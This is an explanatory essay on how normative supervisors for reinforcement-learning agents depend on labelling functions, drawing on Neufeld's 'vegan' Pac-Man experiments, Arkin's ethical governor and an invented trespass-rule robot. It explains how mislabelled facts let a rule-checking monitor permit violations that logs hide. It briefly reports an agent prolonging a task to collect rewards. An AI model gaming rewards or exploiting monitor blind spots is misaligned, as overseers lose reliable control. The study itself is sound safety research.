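# Grounding normative predicates in what a learning agent perceives

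## What a normative supervisor needs to know about the world

A normative supervisor is a software module that checks the actions open to an agent against a set of explicit rules, and blocks, ranks or penalises those that break them. The agent is usually a learning program, such as one that plays a game or steers a car, and has found by trial and error what earns a good score. The rules come from outside the learning process, from law, an operator's policy or somebody's ethics, and use normative predicates such as "harm", "trespass" or "emergency". None of these predicates appears in the agent's input, which consists of coordinates, pixel values or lines of text. Before a rule can apply, some component has to decide whether, for example, a given arrangement of pixels is a trespass. Computer scientists call that component the labelling function. If its output is wrong, the supervisor can apply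 the rules correctly to that output and still permit an action that breaks them.

Emery Neufeld, a computer scientist at TU Wien, and colleagues introduced the normative supervisor in 2021. Their version removes forbidden actions from the agent's options, and when every available action breaks some rule, it ranks them by how much of the rule set each one violates. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, instead used the same module during training to determine when the agent is punished. The test case was a Pac-Man agent forbidden to eat ghosts.

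### States, actions and labels

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through reward. At each step the agent is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a number, the reward, and the environment passes to a new state $s'$. The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, a tuple $\langle S, A, R, P \rangle$. Here $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $R(s,a)$ the reward, and $P(s,a,s')$ the probability of landing in $s'$ after taking $a$ in $s$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, and not on the route that led there. A policy $\pi: S \to A$ picks an action for every state. Learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

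$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_{t} \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

This model contains no rules. A labelled Markov decision process adds two things to it: a set $AP$ of atomic propositions, which are statements either true or false in a given state, and a labelling function $L: S \to 2^{AP}$. Here $2^{AP}$ is the set of all subsets of $AP$, so $L(s)$ is the set of propositions that hold in $s$. Any proposition not in $L(s)$ counts as false. This convention causes considerable problems later, because the labels are the same whether there is no pedestrian or the camera missed the pedestrian.

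In a toy town of three cells by three, a car waits at a stop line in the bottom middle cell, facing a traffic light, and a side street leads to the right from the junction ahead. The state records the car's cell, the colour of the light (red or green) and whether a pedestrian is in the side street, which makes 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 states. Let $AP$ = {line, red, person}. When the car is at the line, the light is red and the side street is empty, $L(s)$ = {line, red}. If a pedestrian is then in the side street, $L(s)$ = {line, red, person}. When the car is in the top left corner, the light is green and the side street is empty, $L(s)$ is the empty set.

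### What the rules do with the labels

In Neufeld's traffic code for the town, a driver may not proceed at a red light but may turn right at one if it is safe. Both rules are regulative norms, which oblige, forbid or permit. Neufeld writes these norms as $\mathbf{O}(p|q)$, $\mathbf{F}(p|q)$ and $\mathbf{P}(p|q)$, for "$p$ is obligatory, forbidden or permitted when $q$ holds". In the prohibition on proceeding, the red light is the trigger, the fact that brings the rule into force.

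The code does not work yet because it relies on knowledge the machine lacks. A human driver knows that turning right is a way of proceeding and has some idea of what "safe" means. To supply this knowledge, the code needs constitutive norms, which have the form "in context $c$, $A$ counts as $B$". Neufeld adds two: turning right counts as proceeding, and moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe. In the toy town, turning right while the label "person" is present will count as unsafe.

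Permission comes in two strengths. An action has weak permission when no rule in force forbids it. It has strong permission when a rule explicitly allows it, and such a rule can act as an exception that overrides a prohibition. For a car at the stop line the code gives these results:

| Labels | Straight on | Turn right | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| line | weakly permitted | weakly permitted | weakly permitted |
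| line, red | forbidden | strongly permitted | weakly permitted |
| line, red, person | forbidden | forbidden | weakly permitted |
| line, person | weakly permitted | weakly permitted | weakly permitted |

The last row is correct. The code lets the car turn into the pedestrian on a green light because its author wrote the safety condition only into the exception for red lights. Weak permission allows anything the rules don't prohibit, including dangerous actions the rule-writer didn't foresee.

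Neufeld's supervisor reaches verdicts of this kind with defeasible deontic logic, a formal language in which a conclusion about duty stands unless a contrary fact, a conflicting rule or an exception defeats it. The labels are entered as facts and the norms as rules, and a theorem prover works out whether it follows that a given action is prohibited. The method requires only what Neufeld calls a "simple labelling function", not a model of how the environment behaves.

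### When the agent sees only part of the state

"Simple" is fair for a board game, where the program holds the whole state in memory and can look up where each piece stands, but much less fair for a street. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out that a car has to determine whether a pedestrian is crossing, or what colour the light is, from noisy or obstructed cameras and laser sensors. They conclude that labelling functions in practical settings are necessarily noisy and uncertain.

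The formal model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process. It keeps the states, actions, rewards and transitions, and adds a set of observations $O$ and a distribution $\omega(o|s)$, the probability of receiving observation $o$ when the true state is $s$. The agent gets $o$ and never $s$. What it can keep is a belief $b$, a probability for each state it might be in, and Bayes' rule says how to revise that belief after taking action $a$ and observing $o$:

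$$b'(s') = \frac{\omega(o|s') \sum_{s} P(s,a,s')\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} \omega(o|s'') \sum_{s} P(s,a,s'')\, b(s)}.$$

The sum in the numerator is the predicted probability of the new state, and the factor in front of it gives more weight to states that would have made this observation likely. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the light in the toy town is red 40 per cent of the time, and that it does not change while the camera takes its picture. When the light is red the camera returns "red" in 90 per cent of cases. When the light is green it still returns "red" in 20 per cent, perhaps because of reflections. The camera now returns "red":

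$$b'(\text{red}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.36}{0.48} = 0.75.$$

Had it returned "green", the same sum would have put the probability of a red light at 0.04/0.52, or about 0.08.

The supervisor described above cannot use a probability such as 0.75 because it takes a list of true propositions. Somebody has to choose a cut-off above which "red" goes on the list, and the list does not record the remaining doubt. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a mining robot that cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, a worthless mineral that resembles it. The robot's estimates fall on the right side of a 0.5 cut-off in every cell of its grid except one, a pyrite cell to which it gives a 0.6 chance of gold. If the robot digs there, the label "gold" goes into the record and every later step relies on it.

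Their formal set-up differs from the toy town in two ways. The true labels attach to transitions $(s, a, s')$ rather than single states, which allows propositions such as "the robot has just dug up gold". And because the agent cannot consult the true labelling function when it acts, it uses a model that estimates the relevant features from the whole history of observations and actions. They also prove that showing the agent the true labels would not change the best possible behaviour if the state is fully visible, but can change it if the state is partly hidden, because a correct label then gives the agent information about what it cannot see.

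### Counting the errors

A false negative is a missing label for a fact that holds, and a false positive is a label for a fact that does not hold. In a thousand arrivals at the toy junction, the light is red 400 times and green 600 times. With a cut-off of 0.5, the label matches the camera's output. It is correctly present at 360 red lights, missing at the other 40, and wrongly present at 120 green lights. In the 40 false negatives, the prohibition never comes into force, so the car may drive straight on. The 120 false positives only make the car wait needlessly.

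Lowering the cut-off to 0.05 removes all 40 dangerous cases, since even a "green" reading leaves a belief of 0.08 in "red". But "red" is then on the list every time, so the car never drives straight on again. A conservative default, meaning a rule that errs on the side of restraint when in doubt, always has a drawback of this kind.

The designer's wording of the proposition determines which error is dangerous. The toy code treats the absence of the label "person" as safety, so a missed pedestrian turns a forbidden right turn into a strongly permitted one. If the designer had instead required a positive label "clear", a missed label would keep the car at the line, and the dangerous error would be a false positive, where the label is present but the street is not clear.

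Choosing a cut-off sensibly requires calibrated probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it assigns probability $p$, the fact holds in a fraction $p$. The toy camera meets this condition for "red" readings, since 360 of the 480 come from red lights, matching the assigned probability of 75 per cent. If dirt on the lens cuts the share of red lights it detects from 90 per cent to 50, 200 of its 680 "green" readings will occur at red lights. The true chance of red after a "green" reading will then be 29 per cent, but the software, still using the old figures, will put it at 8 per cent. Calibration also does not guarantee accuracy. A device that ignored the camera and always gave a 40 per cent probability of red would be perfectly calibrated but no help to a driver.

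### Why a label can be wrong

Dirt and reflections are noise that sometimes makes the sensor, or the classifier behind it, misread a colour that is in view. Better hardware, more training data and a well-chosen cut-off all reduce these errors, and anyone with a record of the true colours can measure by how much.

When a pedestrian is behind a parked van, the label "person" will be missing even if the camera works perfectly and the classifier describes the image correctly. Better classification of this one image can't fix that, because the pedestrian is out of view. The agent has to remember that someone walked behind the van a moment ago, edge forward for a better look, or assume that vans hide people.

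The word "safe" is hard to apply even with complete information. Neufeld offers the one-metre rule as only one of possibly many conditions for safety, and a rule-writer could as well have chosen two metres or made the distance depend on speed. Two careful people who know every position and velocity at the junction may still disagree about whether a turn was safe, much as lawyers disagree about what counts as a vehicle under the by-law "No vehicles in the park". Until somebody decides whose judgement will count as the truth, there are no agreed labels against which to measure error rates and calibration.

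### An early case: the ethical governor

A military design that predates the normative supervisor by more than a decade made permission depend on perceived categories. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin (2009) reported to the US Army Research Office on a three-year project at the Georgia Institute of Technology to give armed robots an artificial "conscience". Its main component, the ethical governor, sat between the robot's controller and its weapons. The perceptual system had to give every candidate target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a measure of certainty. Operators set a certainty threshold for each class before the mission. A target below the threshold was ineligible, though the robot could manoeuvre to get a better view. The governor held fire by default. It released a weapon only if the identification was certain enough,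 no active prohibition applied, and at least one active rule required the attack, so weak permission, the mere absence of a prohibition, was not enough. It also had to find a weapon and firing position that kept the expected damage to bystanders within a limit. Otherwise, it suppressed the attack and the robot continued its mission.

Arkin's group tested the governor only in simulation. In one run, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack under a rule protecting cultural property. The drone had already identified the soldiers with confidence, so the run tested the rules but not the recognition. A missing "enemy" label would have stopped the attack, but a missing "landmark" label would have kept the prohibition from applying, because the rule required the target to be both identified and close to a cultural landmark.

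Critics of autonomous weapons questioned whether machines could correctly label people as civilians or combatants. The law of armed conflict requires the parties to "at all times distinguish between the civilian population and combatants", a rule that *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) applies to these weapons. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009), the computer scientist Noel Sharkey listed their inability to do this as one of the two most serious ethical concerns about robot weapons. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he objected partly to noise in what machines perceive, noting that British teenagers defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. His deeper objection was that nobody has a definition of a civilian adequate for translation into computer code. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that some of the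 relevant facts are not visible, since telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding the intentions behind the person's actions.

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin argued that a robot need not protect itself, so it can default to acting conservatively when identification is doubtful, where a frightened soldier might shoot. This default works well for noisy perception if the certainty measure is calibrated. It helps much less with a category that nobody has managed to define, because the robot can then be certain only about whatever substitute the programmer chose. Arkin himself listed telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining". Three years later, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he still counted target discrimination as unsolved and supported a moratorium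 on deployment, though not an outright ban. Lawyers have not settled the matter either. Sari (2026) asks what the legal duty to verify a target demands of an autonomous weapon, and argues that operational and legal criteria narrow a pool of candidates over several stages, so even a genuinely autonomous weapon does not automate the whole selection process.

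## Pac-Man forbidden to eat ghosts: a supervisor with hand-written labels

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the title character moves through a maze, eating food pellets and avoiding ghosts. After Pac-Man eats one of the two "power pellets", the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can eat them too. In 2021 Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave a learning agent that plays this game a single rule, that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. They called this version "vegan" Pac-Man.

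The rule against eating ghosts lowers the best possible score from 2,170 to 1,370. The maze measures 20 cells by 11 and holds 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which wander at random. The agent earns 10 points for eating a food pellet, 200 for eating a scared ghost and 500 for clearing the maze. It loses 1 point for each step and 500 for colliding with an ordinary ghost, which also ends the game. The agent uses Q-learning, which learns an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It then picks the action with the highest estimate.

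Since the game program knows where every piece stands, sensor noise cannot explain whatever still goes wrong.

### From coordinates to forbidden moves

Suppose Pac-Man stands in column 2, row 3, with no walls nearby, and a scared ghost is one cell to the north, in column 2, row 4. Pac-Man can go north, south, east or west, or stop. Before the agent chooses, a translator inside the supervisor writes the situation down as three facts:

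$$\textit{pacman}_{2,3}, \quad \textit{ghost}_{2,4}, \quad \textit{scared}_{ghost}.$$

Neither these facts nor the list of moves mentions eating. The designers had to supply the connection from their knowledge of the game: Pac-Man eats a ghost when the ghost is scared and the two end up in the same cell. The translator therefore generates a rule for the current positions,

$$\textit{pacman}_{2,3},\ \textit{ghost}_{2,4} \rightarrow_C \textit{inNorthRange}.$$

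The plain arrow marks a rule without exceptions, and the $C$ marks it as a constitutive norm, under which a ghost at that spot counts as being in range to the north. The translator writes new rules of this kind at every step because the theorem prover runs faster on a short list than on one covering every possible position.

The prohibition itself is $\Rightarrow_O \neg \textit{eat}$. The double arrow marks a rule that other rules can override, the $O$ marks its conclusion as a duty, and the empty left-hand side means that it needs no trigger. A further constitutive norm connects the prohibition to a move Pac-Man can make. If the ghost is scared and in north range, moving north counts as eating it. The authors restate this in terms of duties, since a duty not to eat then implies a duty not to go north:

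$$\textit{scared}_{ghost},\ \textit{inNorthRange},\ O(\neg \textit{eat}) \Rightarrow_O \neg \textit{North}.$$

The theorem prover, a program called SPINdle, now sorts the rules. A rule is applicable if all its conditions hold, and its conclusion then follows. It is discarded if a condition is missing. It is defeated if its conditions hold but an exception or a stronger rule overrides it. Each move has its own version of the last rule, with these results:

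| Move | Cell Pac-Man would occupy | Ghost's distance from that cell | Rule against the move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | (2,4) | 0 | applicable | forbidden |
| Stop | (2,3) | 1 | applicable | forbidden |
| East | (3,3) | 2 | discarded | weakly permitted |
| West | (1,3) | 2 | discarded | weakly permitted |
| South | (2,2) | 2 | discarded | weakly permitted |

The supervisor removes North and Stop from the list, and the agent takes the remaining move with the highest $Q$. If the prover finds every move forbidden, the supervisor scores each move by assuming it is obligatory, counting the rules that apply and subtracting the number that this assumption defeats. It then offers the agent the moves with the highest score.

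No rule is defeated in this example, because the vegan rule has no exceptions. A longer study, *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022), added an exception. Under its "all-or-nothing" variant, Pac-Man may eat any ghost once it has eaten one. After the first ghost, the supervisor keeps the label "violated" among its facts for the rest of the game. That label activates a defeater, a rule that blocks the duty not to eat ghosts but proves nothing itself. The rule against going north then lacks one of its conditions, so the prover discards it. In 1,000 games Pac-Man ate 97 ghosts but broke the rule 55 times, because eating the other 42 was strongly permitted once the label was in place.

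### Caution built into the range rule

The table forbids Stop because the ghost might walk into Pac-Man. A ghost counts as in range of a move if it is at most one step from the cell where that move would leave Pac-Man. The paper calls this a "cautious" model of action, because the supervisor treats a move as a violation if it could reasonably lead to one.

Suppose the scared ghost is two cells north of Pac-Man instead of one. If Pac-Man goes north, it eats the ghost only if the ghost steps south into the same cell. If the ghost is equally likely to move in any of four open directions, that happens one time in four. In the other three cases, "moving north counts as eating" is a false positive. The range rule is thus a conservative default. The program knows every position exactly but not the ghost's next step, and the designers chose to accept detours because of that uncertainty.

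The 2021 paper sets the distance at "one or fewer", but the 2022 paper describes it only as a distance of 1. Taken literally, the later wording would exclude a ghost already in the target cell, the only position where a collision is certain. The mistake is probably in the description rather than the program, but a prover would have applied either version without flagging an error.

The cautious range rule also hides differences between moves. In one recorded position, a scared ghost stood immediately east of Pac-Man and another was around a corner to the northwest. Moving east would have run Pac-Man straight into a ghost, while moving west or stopping only risked meeting one. The range rule counted all three as eating a ghost, so the vegan rule did not favor any of them. Neufeld and colleagues added a rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so standing still, and the supervisor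 then recommended stopping.

### The six tests

Neufeld and colleagues ran six tests of 100 games each. They trained a "safe" agent that could not tell scared ghosts from ordinary ones, so it learned to avoid both. They also trained a "hungry" agent that could tell them apart and learned to hunt the scared ones. The "vegetarian" version of the rule protects only the blue ghost.

| Agent | Rule in the supervisor | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
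|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | no supervisor | 88% | 1,189.4 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Hungry | no supervisor | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Safe | vegan | 89% | 1,193.4 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hungry | vegan | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hungry | vegetarian | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Hungry | vegetarian, plus a "danger" rule | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The supervisor had a large effect on the hungry agent, which ate about 170 ghosts in 100 games without it and none with it. The agent's average score fell by about 290 points, somewhat less than the 340 points that 1.7 ghosts per game are worth. The differences in games won are too small to draw much from in batches of 100 games.

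The hungry vegan agent's perfect result was not repeated in a longer test. When Neufeld and colleagues trained the agent for longer and ran 1,000 games, it ate 43 ghosts under the vegan rule, compared with about 1,740 without a supervisor. This was a reduction of more than 97 per cent. The agent won 90.7 per cent of games with the supervisor and 90.9 per cent without it.

Most of the remaining violations came from stuck states, positions in which the supervisor leaves no permitted move. The vegan rule provably produces only two kinds: a corridor or corner with a scared ghost on each side of Pac-Man, and a dead end with a scared ghost at its entrance. Anywhere else, two ghosts cannot block every exit. The supervisor checks one move at a time and cannot steer away from a trap several moves ahead, so better labels for the current position would not help.

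### The power pellet: a label that became true too late

Under the vegetarian rule, two ghosts can't trap Pac-Man between them, because it may eat the orange one. Yet Pac-Man ate one blue ghost in the 100 games. The authors used the game records to trace this to a position where Pac-Man and an ordinary blue ghost were both about to enter a cell containing a power pellet.

The blue ghost was not scared when the supervisor checked the position, so the label "scared" was correctly absent. The prover therefore discarded the rule against the move, and the move was weakly permitted. Pac-Man then moved onto the pellet, and the game changed the ghost's state to scared. The game determined which of them had been eaten only after this change, when the ghost was already edible.

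Every label was correct at the moment of the check, but the rule concerns the result of a move, and "scared" describes the board before the move. The designers had handled this problem for positions, since "in north range" covers where the ghost might be a moment later, but not for the ghost's condition. They could have added a constitutive norm under which entering a power pellet's cell with a ghost in range counts as eating the ghost. That norm would have required the positions of the power pellets, and the translator gave the supervisor only the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts were scared, and the available moves.

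The 2021 paper compares the case to an agent acting unethically because it "has no way of recognizing that it is unethical". The 2022 paper compares it to an agent whose circumstances change after it has committed itself. The earlier comparison fits better, because Pac-Man's own move causes the change, and eating a power pellet always scares the ghosts. Anyone who knows the rules of the game could have predicted the result, but the supervisor lacked the facts to do so.

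A mistake of this kind is also hard for the supervisor to detect. The 2022 version stored a description of the position whenever it found no permitted move, but here it had found one, and by its own rules no violation took place. The eaten ghost appears in the results because they include a count of ghosts eaten as well as norms broken. Outside a game, a supervisor's designers may have no such independent count.

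The same case occurred again in a smaller maze, where Neufeld combined the supervisor with penalties during training. The agent ate only one ghost in 1,000 games, when it collided with the ghost just as it ate the power pellet.

### Repair by a "danger" label

To prevent these violations, Neufeld and colleagues looked through the reports and identified four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply. They labelled these places "danger" and added a norm against entering danger. Moving north counts as entering danger if a dangerous place is in range to the north and a ghost is near it. With this norm added, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts in 100 games, but won fewer games and scored lower than before (last row of the table).

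This is weak evidence for the repair, since the difference is only one blue ghost eaten. In the runs of 1,000 games, the better-trained agent ate no blue ghosts with or without the danger rule. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the extra training. For example, the dead end contains no food, so a competent player has no reason to go there. Neufeld and colleagues still keep the rule as an extra safeguard because it did not hurt performance in the longer runs.

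The label "danger" differs from "scared" and "ghost at (2,4)", which describe the state of the game. It is a list of places where the earlier rules had failed, compiled by people who had studied one particular maze. Somebody would have to compile a new list for a new maze.

Pac-Man wins fewer games if the list is too broad. Another experiment was meant to keep vegan Pac-Man from eating power pellets at all, so that the ghosts would never become scared. With the two pellet cells marked as dangerous, Pac-Man ate no ghosts but won only 13.9 per cent of its games. When whole regions of three cells by four around the pellets were marked, it won none, because the regions also contained food it had to eat to finish the game.

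The low win rate with only two forbidden cells is surprising, since Pac-Man can win without power pellets. One reason is that the forbidden cells acted as walls and created new places for ghosts to trap Pac-Man. The other is that the agent had learned to play without the rule. Its preferred move often led onto a power pellet. The supervisor removed that move, and the second-best was sometimes to stop, so Pac-Man could stand still until a ghost caught it.

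### Using the same labels as penalties

A remedy for that last problem is to let the agent meet the rule while it is still learning. Neufeld does this by keeping a second reward function alongside the score:

$$R_{\mathcal{N},p}(s,a) = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } Th(s,\mathcal{N}) \vdash +\partial_O \neg a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of norms, $p$ is a negative number, and $Th(s,\mathcal{N})$ is the list of facts and rules that the translator writes for state $s$. The condition on the right means the prover can derive a prohibition on $a$ from that list. The agent learns separate estimates of future score and future penalties and combines them when it chooses an action. Neufeld proves that the size of $p$ does not affect which policies count as ethical, meaning those that minimize expected penalties.

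The small maze, five cells by three with one ghost, allows a comparison of the two uses of labels over 1,000 games:

| Penalties in training | Filter at run time | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| no | yes | 46.6% | 0.000 |
| yes | no | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| yes | yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

The filter alone stopped the agent from eating ghosts but badly hurt its play. Penalties alone improved its play, but it still ate a sixth as many ghosts as before. With both, the agent won most often and ate only the ghost at the power pellet. Neufeld compares the filtered agent to a car that has to turn back because it learns a road is private only when it gets there, whereas a car trained with penalties can plan a lawful route from the start.

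A wrong label at run time affects the decision at hand, but in training it changes the reward, and what the agent learns from it carries over into later games even if the labels are correct by then. For instance, the power-pellet move earns 200 points for eating the ghost and no penalty, because the prover cannot derive a prohibition from the facts as they stood before the move.

Correct labels in the supervisor are also not enough to train an agent that cannot perceive the distinction they make. In a larger maze, Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts. An ordinary agent with the run-time filter soon used this permission, eating 0.831 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. The agent trained with penalties kept avoiding both colours. Its input gave the number of ghosts nearby but not their colours, so it could not learn that only orange ones brought a penalty. After Neufeld split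 that input into one signal for each colour, the agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and 0.020 orange ones.

Neufeld developed this approach further in 2024. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes the resulting agent, which estimates the reward and the number of violations to expect from each action. It discards actions whose expected violations exceed a limit and takes the most rewarding of the rest. The norms, limits and labels are all given in advance.

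### Restraining bolts and agents that learn from images

Also in 2024, Neufeld, Agata Ciabattoni and Tulcan introduced normative restraining bolts, which replace the theorem prover with a simpler device. Each bolt describes how an agent can break a norm and sets a penalty for doing so. They penalized violations because rewarding compliance had led the agent to prolong a task to collect more rewards.

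Software turns each description into a finite automaton, a small machine that changes state as it reads the labels at each step. For a norm that Pac-Man must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, the automaton starts waiting when the score is 0. If it reads "ate a ghost" first, the duty is fulfilled. If it reads "score 100" first, the agent incurs the fine. The automaton's state becomes part of the agent's input, so the agent can tell whether the duty is still open.

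The bolts also change the timing of the labelling. The automaton reads the labels of the state that follows the move, one of which records that Pac-Man has eaten a blue ghost. As long as the game reports this correctly, eating a ghost at a power pellet is penalised like eating any other. A run-time filter cannot use such a label because it has to assess each move before it happens.

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) combined the bolts with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses or rates the actions. In a maze of 5 by 18 cells, its two types of agent ate about 3.7 and 3.6 ghosts per game without a bolt. With a bolt for the vegan rule, they ate 0.009 and 0.005, averaged over 20 separately trained agents playing 10,000 games each. The average score fell from about 1,490 to between 840 and 870.

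Those agents received a list of 83 features, such as the ghosts' positions. Other agents learned from images of the screen, a setup closer to a robot with a camera. Under the vegan rule, the image-trained agents ate only 0.0009 ghosts per game. Under a vegetarian rule, which here protected the orange ghost, they committed 0.10 violations per game. Agents that learned from features by the same method broke this rule about half as often, and the best feature-trained agents about a quarter as often. The paper attributes the difference to the colours, since scared ghosts turn a very pale orange or blue. The images had also been converted to greyscale, so the agents could tell these colours apart only by brightness.

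These agents learned to play from pixels, but the labels for when Pac-Man had eaten a ghost, and which colour it was, still came to the automaton directly from the game. The agents received the automaton's state alongside the image. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn to obey a rule from images when something else reports every violation correctly.

### Where the labels would come from

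Neufeld and colleagues assume that the labelling function is given, which they call "a strong assumption in many real-world problems". They justify it because it separates the problem of complying with norms from that of extracting labels, and they suggest that another technique, such as object detection from images, could supply the labels. They also expect extracting labels to be hard. False positives would lead to undeserved punishments and false negatives to missed ones, which would slow the learning and make the resulting policy worse.

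Alcaraz's thesis at the University of Luxembourg, which builds on Neufeld's agent, makes the same assumption about a richer set of rules. In its architecture, π-NoCCHIO, software models represent several stakeholders, such as a taxi company and the police, in a debate about whether a norm applies. A function $\epsilon$ turns the state reached after each action into "brute facts", plain facts about the world from which constitutive norms build legal or social ones. The models turn these facts into arguments, some of which attack others, and a judge determines which arguments survive. The judge reports a violation if a norm survives the debate and the agent has not complied with it.

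One of Alcaraz's examples is a ban on stopping on the road. The taxi company's argument that the vehicle is a taxi attacks the ban. That exception is attacked if the taxi is not in service, or by the police argument that there is a parking spot nearby or that this is a high-speed road. If an in-service taxi stops on an ordinary street with no parking nearby, nothing attacks the exception, and the taxi commits no violation. If there is a parking spot nearby, the exception is defeated and the ban applies again. To judge a stop, the system needs five facts: whether the vehicle is on the road, whether it is a taxi, whether it is in service, whether there is parking nearby and what kind of road it is.

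Alcaraz advises designers to make $\epsilon$ produce as many facts as possible without trying to anticipate their use. This makes arguments easier to write, but it adds to what the system must perceive. The thesis leaves extracting the brute facts from observations, instead of receiving them ready-made, to future work and says this would be "a major advance". It calls symbol extraction from continuous environments a long-term problem in AI.

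Studying compliance separately from perception, with exact labels, lets researchers trace a violation to the rules, the training or the order in which the game updates its state. Neufeld and colleagues could find the power-pellet case and prove which positions trap vegan Pac-Man because they did not have to check whether a camera had misread the board. The separation would also let an engineer install a better detector without rewriting the rules, or change a rule without retraining the detector.

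But the separation is only partial, because the rules determine which labels the system needs. The supervisor had no facts about power pellets until a violation showed that they mattered, and the authors added "danger" only after studying where the rules failed. Object detection could find a ghost or a pellet in an image, but it would need somebody's list of places to find "danger". It also would not settle who counts as a person. In Neufeld's 2022 experiment, the top-level norm required Pac-Man to be benevolent. Eating a person counted as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counted as eating a person. That last step was the designer's decision, which no detector could check against the screen.

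None of these Pac-Man experiments used faulty labels, so their results do not show how many ghosts Pac-Man would eat if a detector missed one scared ghost in fifty. The average error rate would not be enough to predict that number, because missing a scared ghost removes the prohibition on eating it, which matters if the ghost is in the next cell but not if it is at the far end of the maze. A detector working from the same greyscale images as the 2026 agents would also have to tell pale orange from pale blue, since under a vegetarian rule that difference determines whether Pac-Man may eat a ghost.

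## A trespass rule with an emergency exception: how one wrong label changes what is permitted

The Pac-Man supervisor always received correct labels. The effect of a wrong label is easiest to follow in a case small enough to work through by hand, so this section uses an invented case in which all the numbers are also invented.

A delivery robot travels along a lane of houses. It carries a first-aid kit and can call the emergency services. At each gate it can enter or pass by, and its operator has given it one rule: do not enter private land unless the owner consents or someone inside is injured. The robot has learned that cutting across gardens saves time, so it enters wherever its normative supervisor lets it.

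### The rule in defeasible form

In the logic that Neufeld and colleagues use, the rule becomes three:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{trespass rule:}\quad & \textit{private} \Rightarrow_O \neg \textit{enter}\\
\text{consent exception:}\quad & \textit{consent} \rightsquigarrow_O \textit{enter}\\
\text{injury exception:}\quad & \textit{injured} \rightsquigarrow_O \textit{enter}
\end{aligned}$$

The double arrow marks a rule that allows exceptions, as in the Pac-Man rules. The wavy arrow marks a defeater, which this logic uses to express a permission. Here, the defeater lifts the duty not to enter without creating a duty to enter.

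The theorem prover concludes that entry is forbidden if the list of labels includes "private" but neither "consent" nor "injured", because the trespass rule then applies and no exception does. In every other case the robot may enter. The permission is strong if an exception applied and weak if nothing forbade entry in the first place. The verdict is the same either way, because the logic defines permission as the absence of a contrary duty. Only the prover's log of which rules applied shows the difference.

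### Four single errors

With consent absent throughout, the labels "private" and "injured" can each go wrong in two ways:

| Facts at the gate | Correct verdict | Error | Verdict after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| private, nobody injured | forbidden | "private" missing | weakly permitted |
| private, nobody injured | forbidden | "injured" falsely present | strongly permitted |
| public, nobody injured | weakly permitted | "private" falsely present | forbidden |
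| private, someone injured | strongly permitted | "injured" missing | forbidden |

A false negative on the trigger lets the robot in, while a false negative on an exception keeps it out. False positives have the opposite effects. A detector with few false negatives is therefore not necessarily safe, because the effect of an error depends on whether the word being detected belongs to the trigger or the exception.

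The wrongful permission caused by a false "injured" label is also easier to find afterwards than the one caused by a missing "private" label. When "private" is missing, the prover discards all three rules, and the log looks the same as the log for a public footpath. When "injured" is falsely present, the log shows that the injury exception applied, and the operator can check the camera footage to see whether anyone was hurt. An auditor could check every strong permission in an afternoon, but finding the missing "private" labels would mean checking nearly every move the robot made.

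A false "injured" label can also block prohibitions other than the trespass rule. Suppose the operator adds a rule against crossing a police cordon, $\textit{cordon} \Rightarrow_O \neg \textit{enter}$. If the "private" label is missing, the cordon rule still applies, but a false "injured" label blocks both prohibitions, because a defeater for entering attacks every rule against entering that the author has not ranked above it. An exception written for gardens would then let the robot cross the cordon.

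Two errors can cancel out. If the detector labels a public path "private" and also reports an injury that has not happened, the rule permits the robot to enter, which is the correct verdict. A test that compared only verdicts would score this as a success.

### Treating unknown facts as false

As in the toy junction example, the prover treats a missing label as false, a convention that logicians call the closed-world assumption. This is a cautious default for exceptions, since the prohibition stands unless an injury is confirmed. But it is dangerous for the conditions that trigger a rule. If fog hides the sign on a gate, the prover doesn't apply the trespass rule and so doesn't prohibit entry.

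One repair works like the label "clear" at the toy junction. The operator can forbid entry everywhere and permit it where the label "public" is present, which turns the trigger into an exception:

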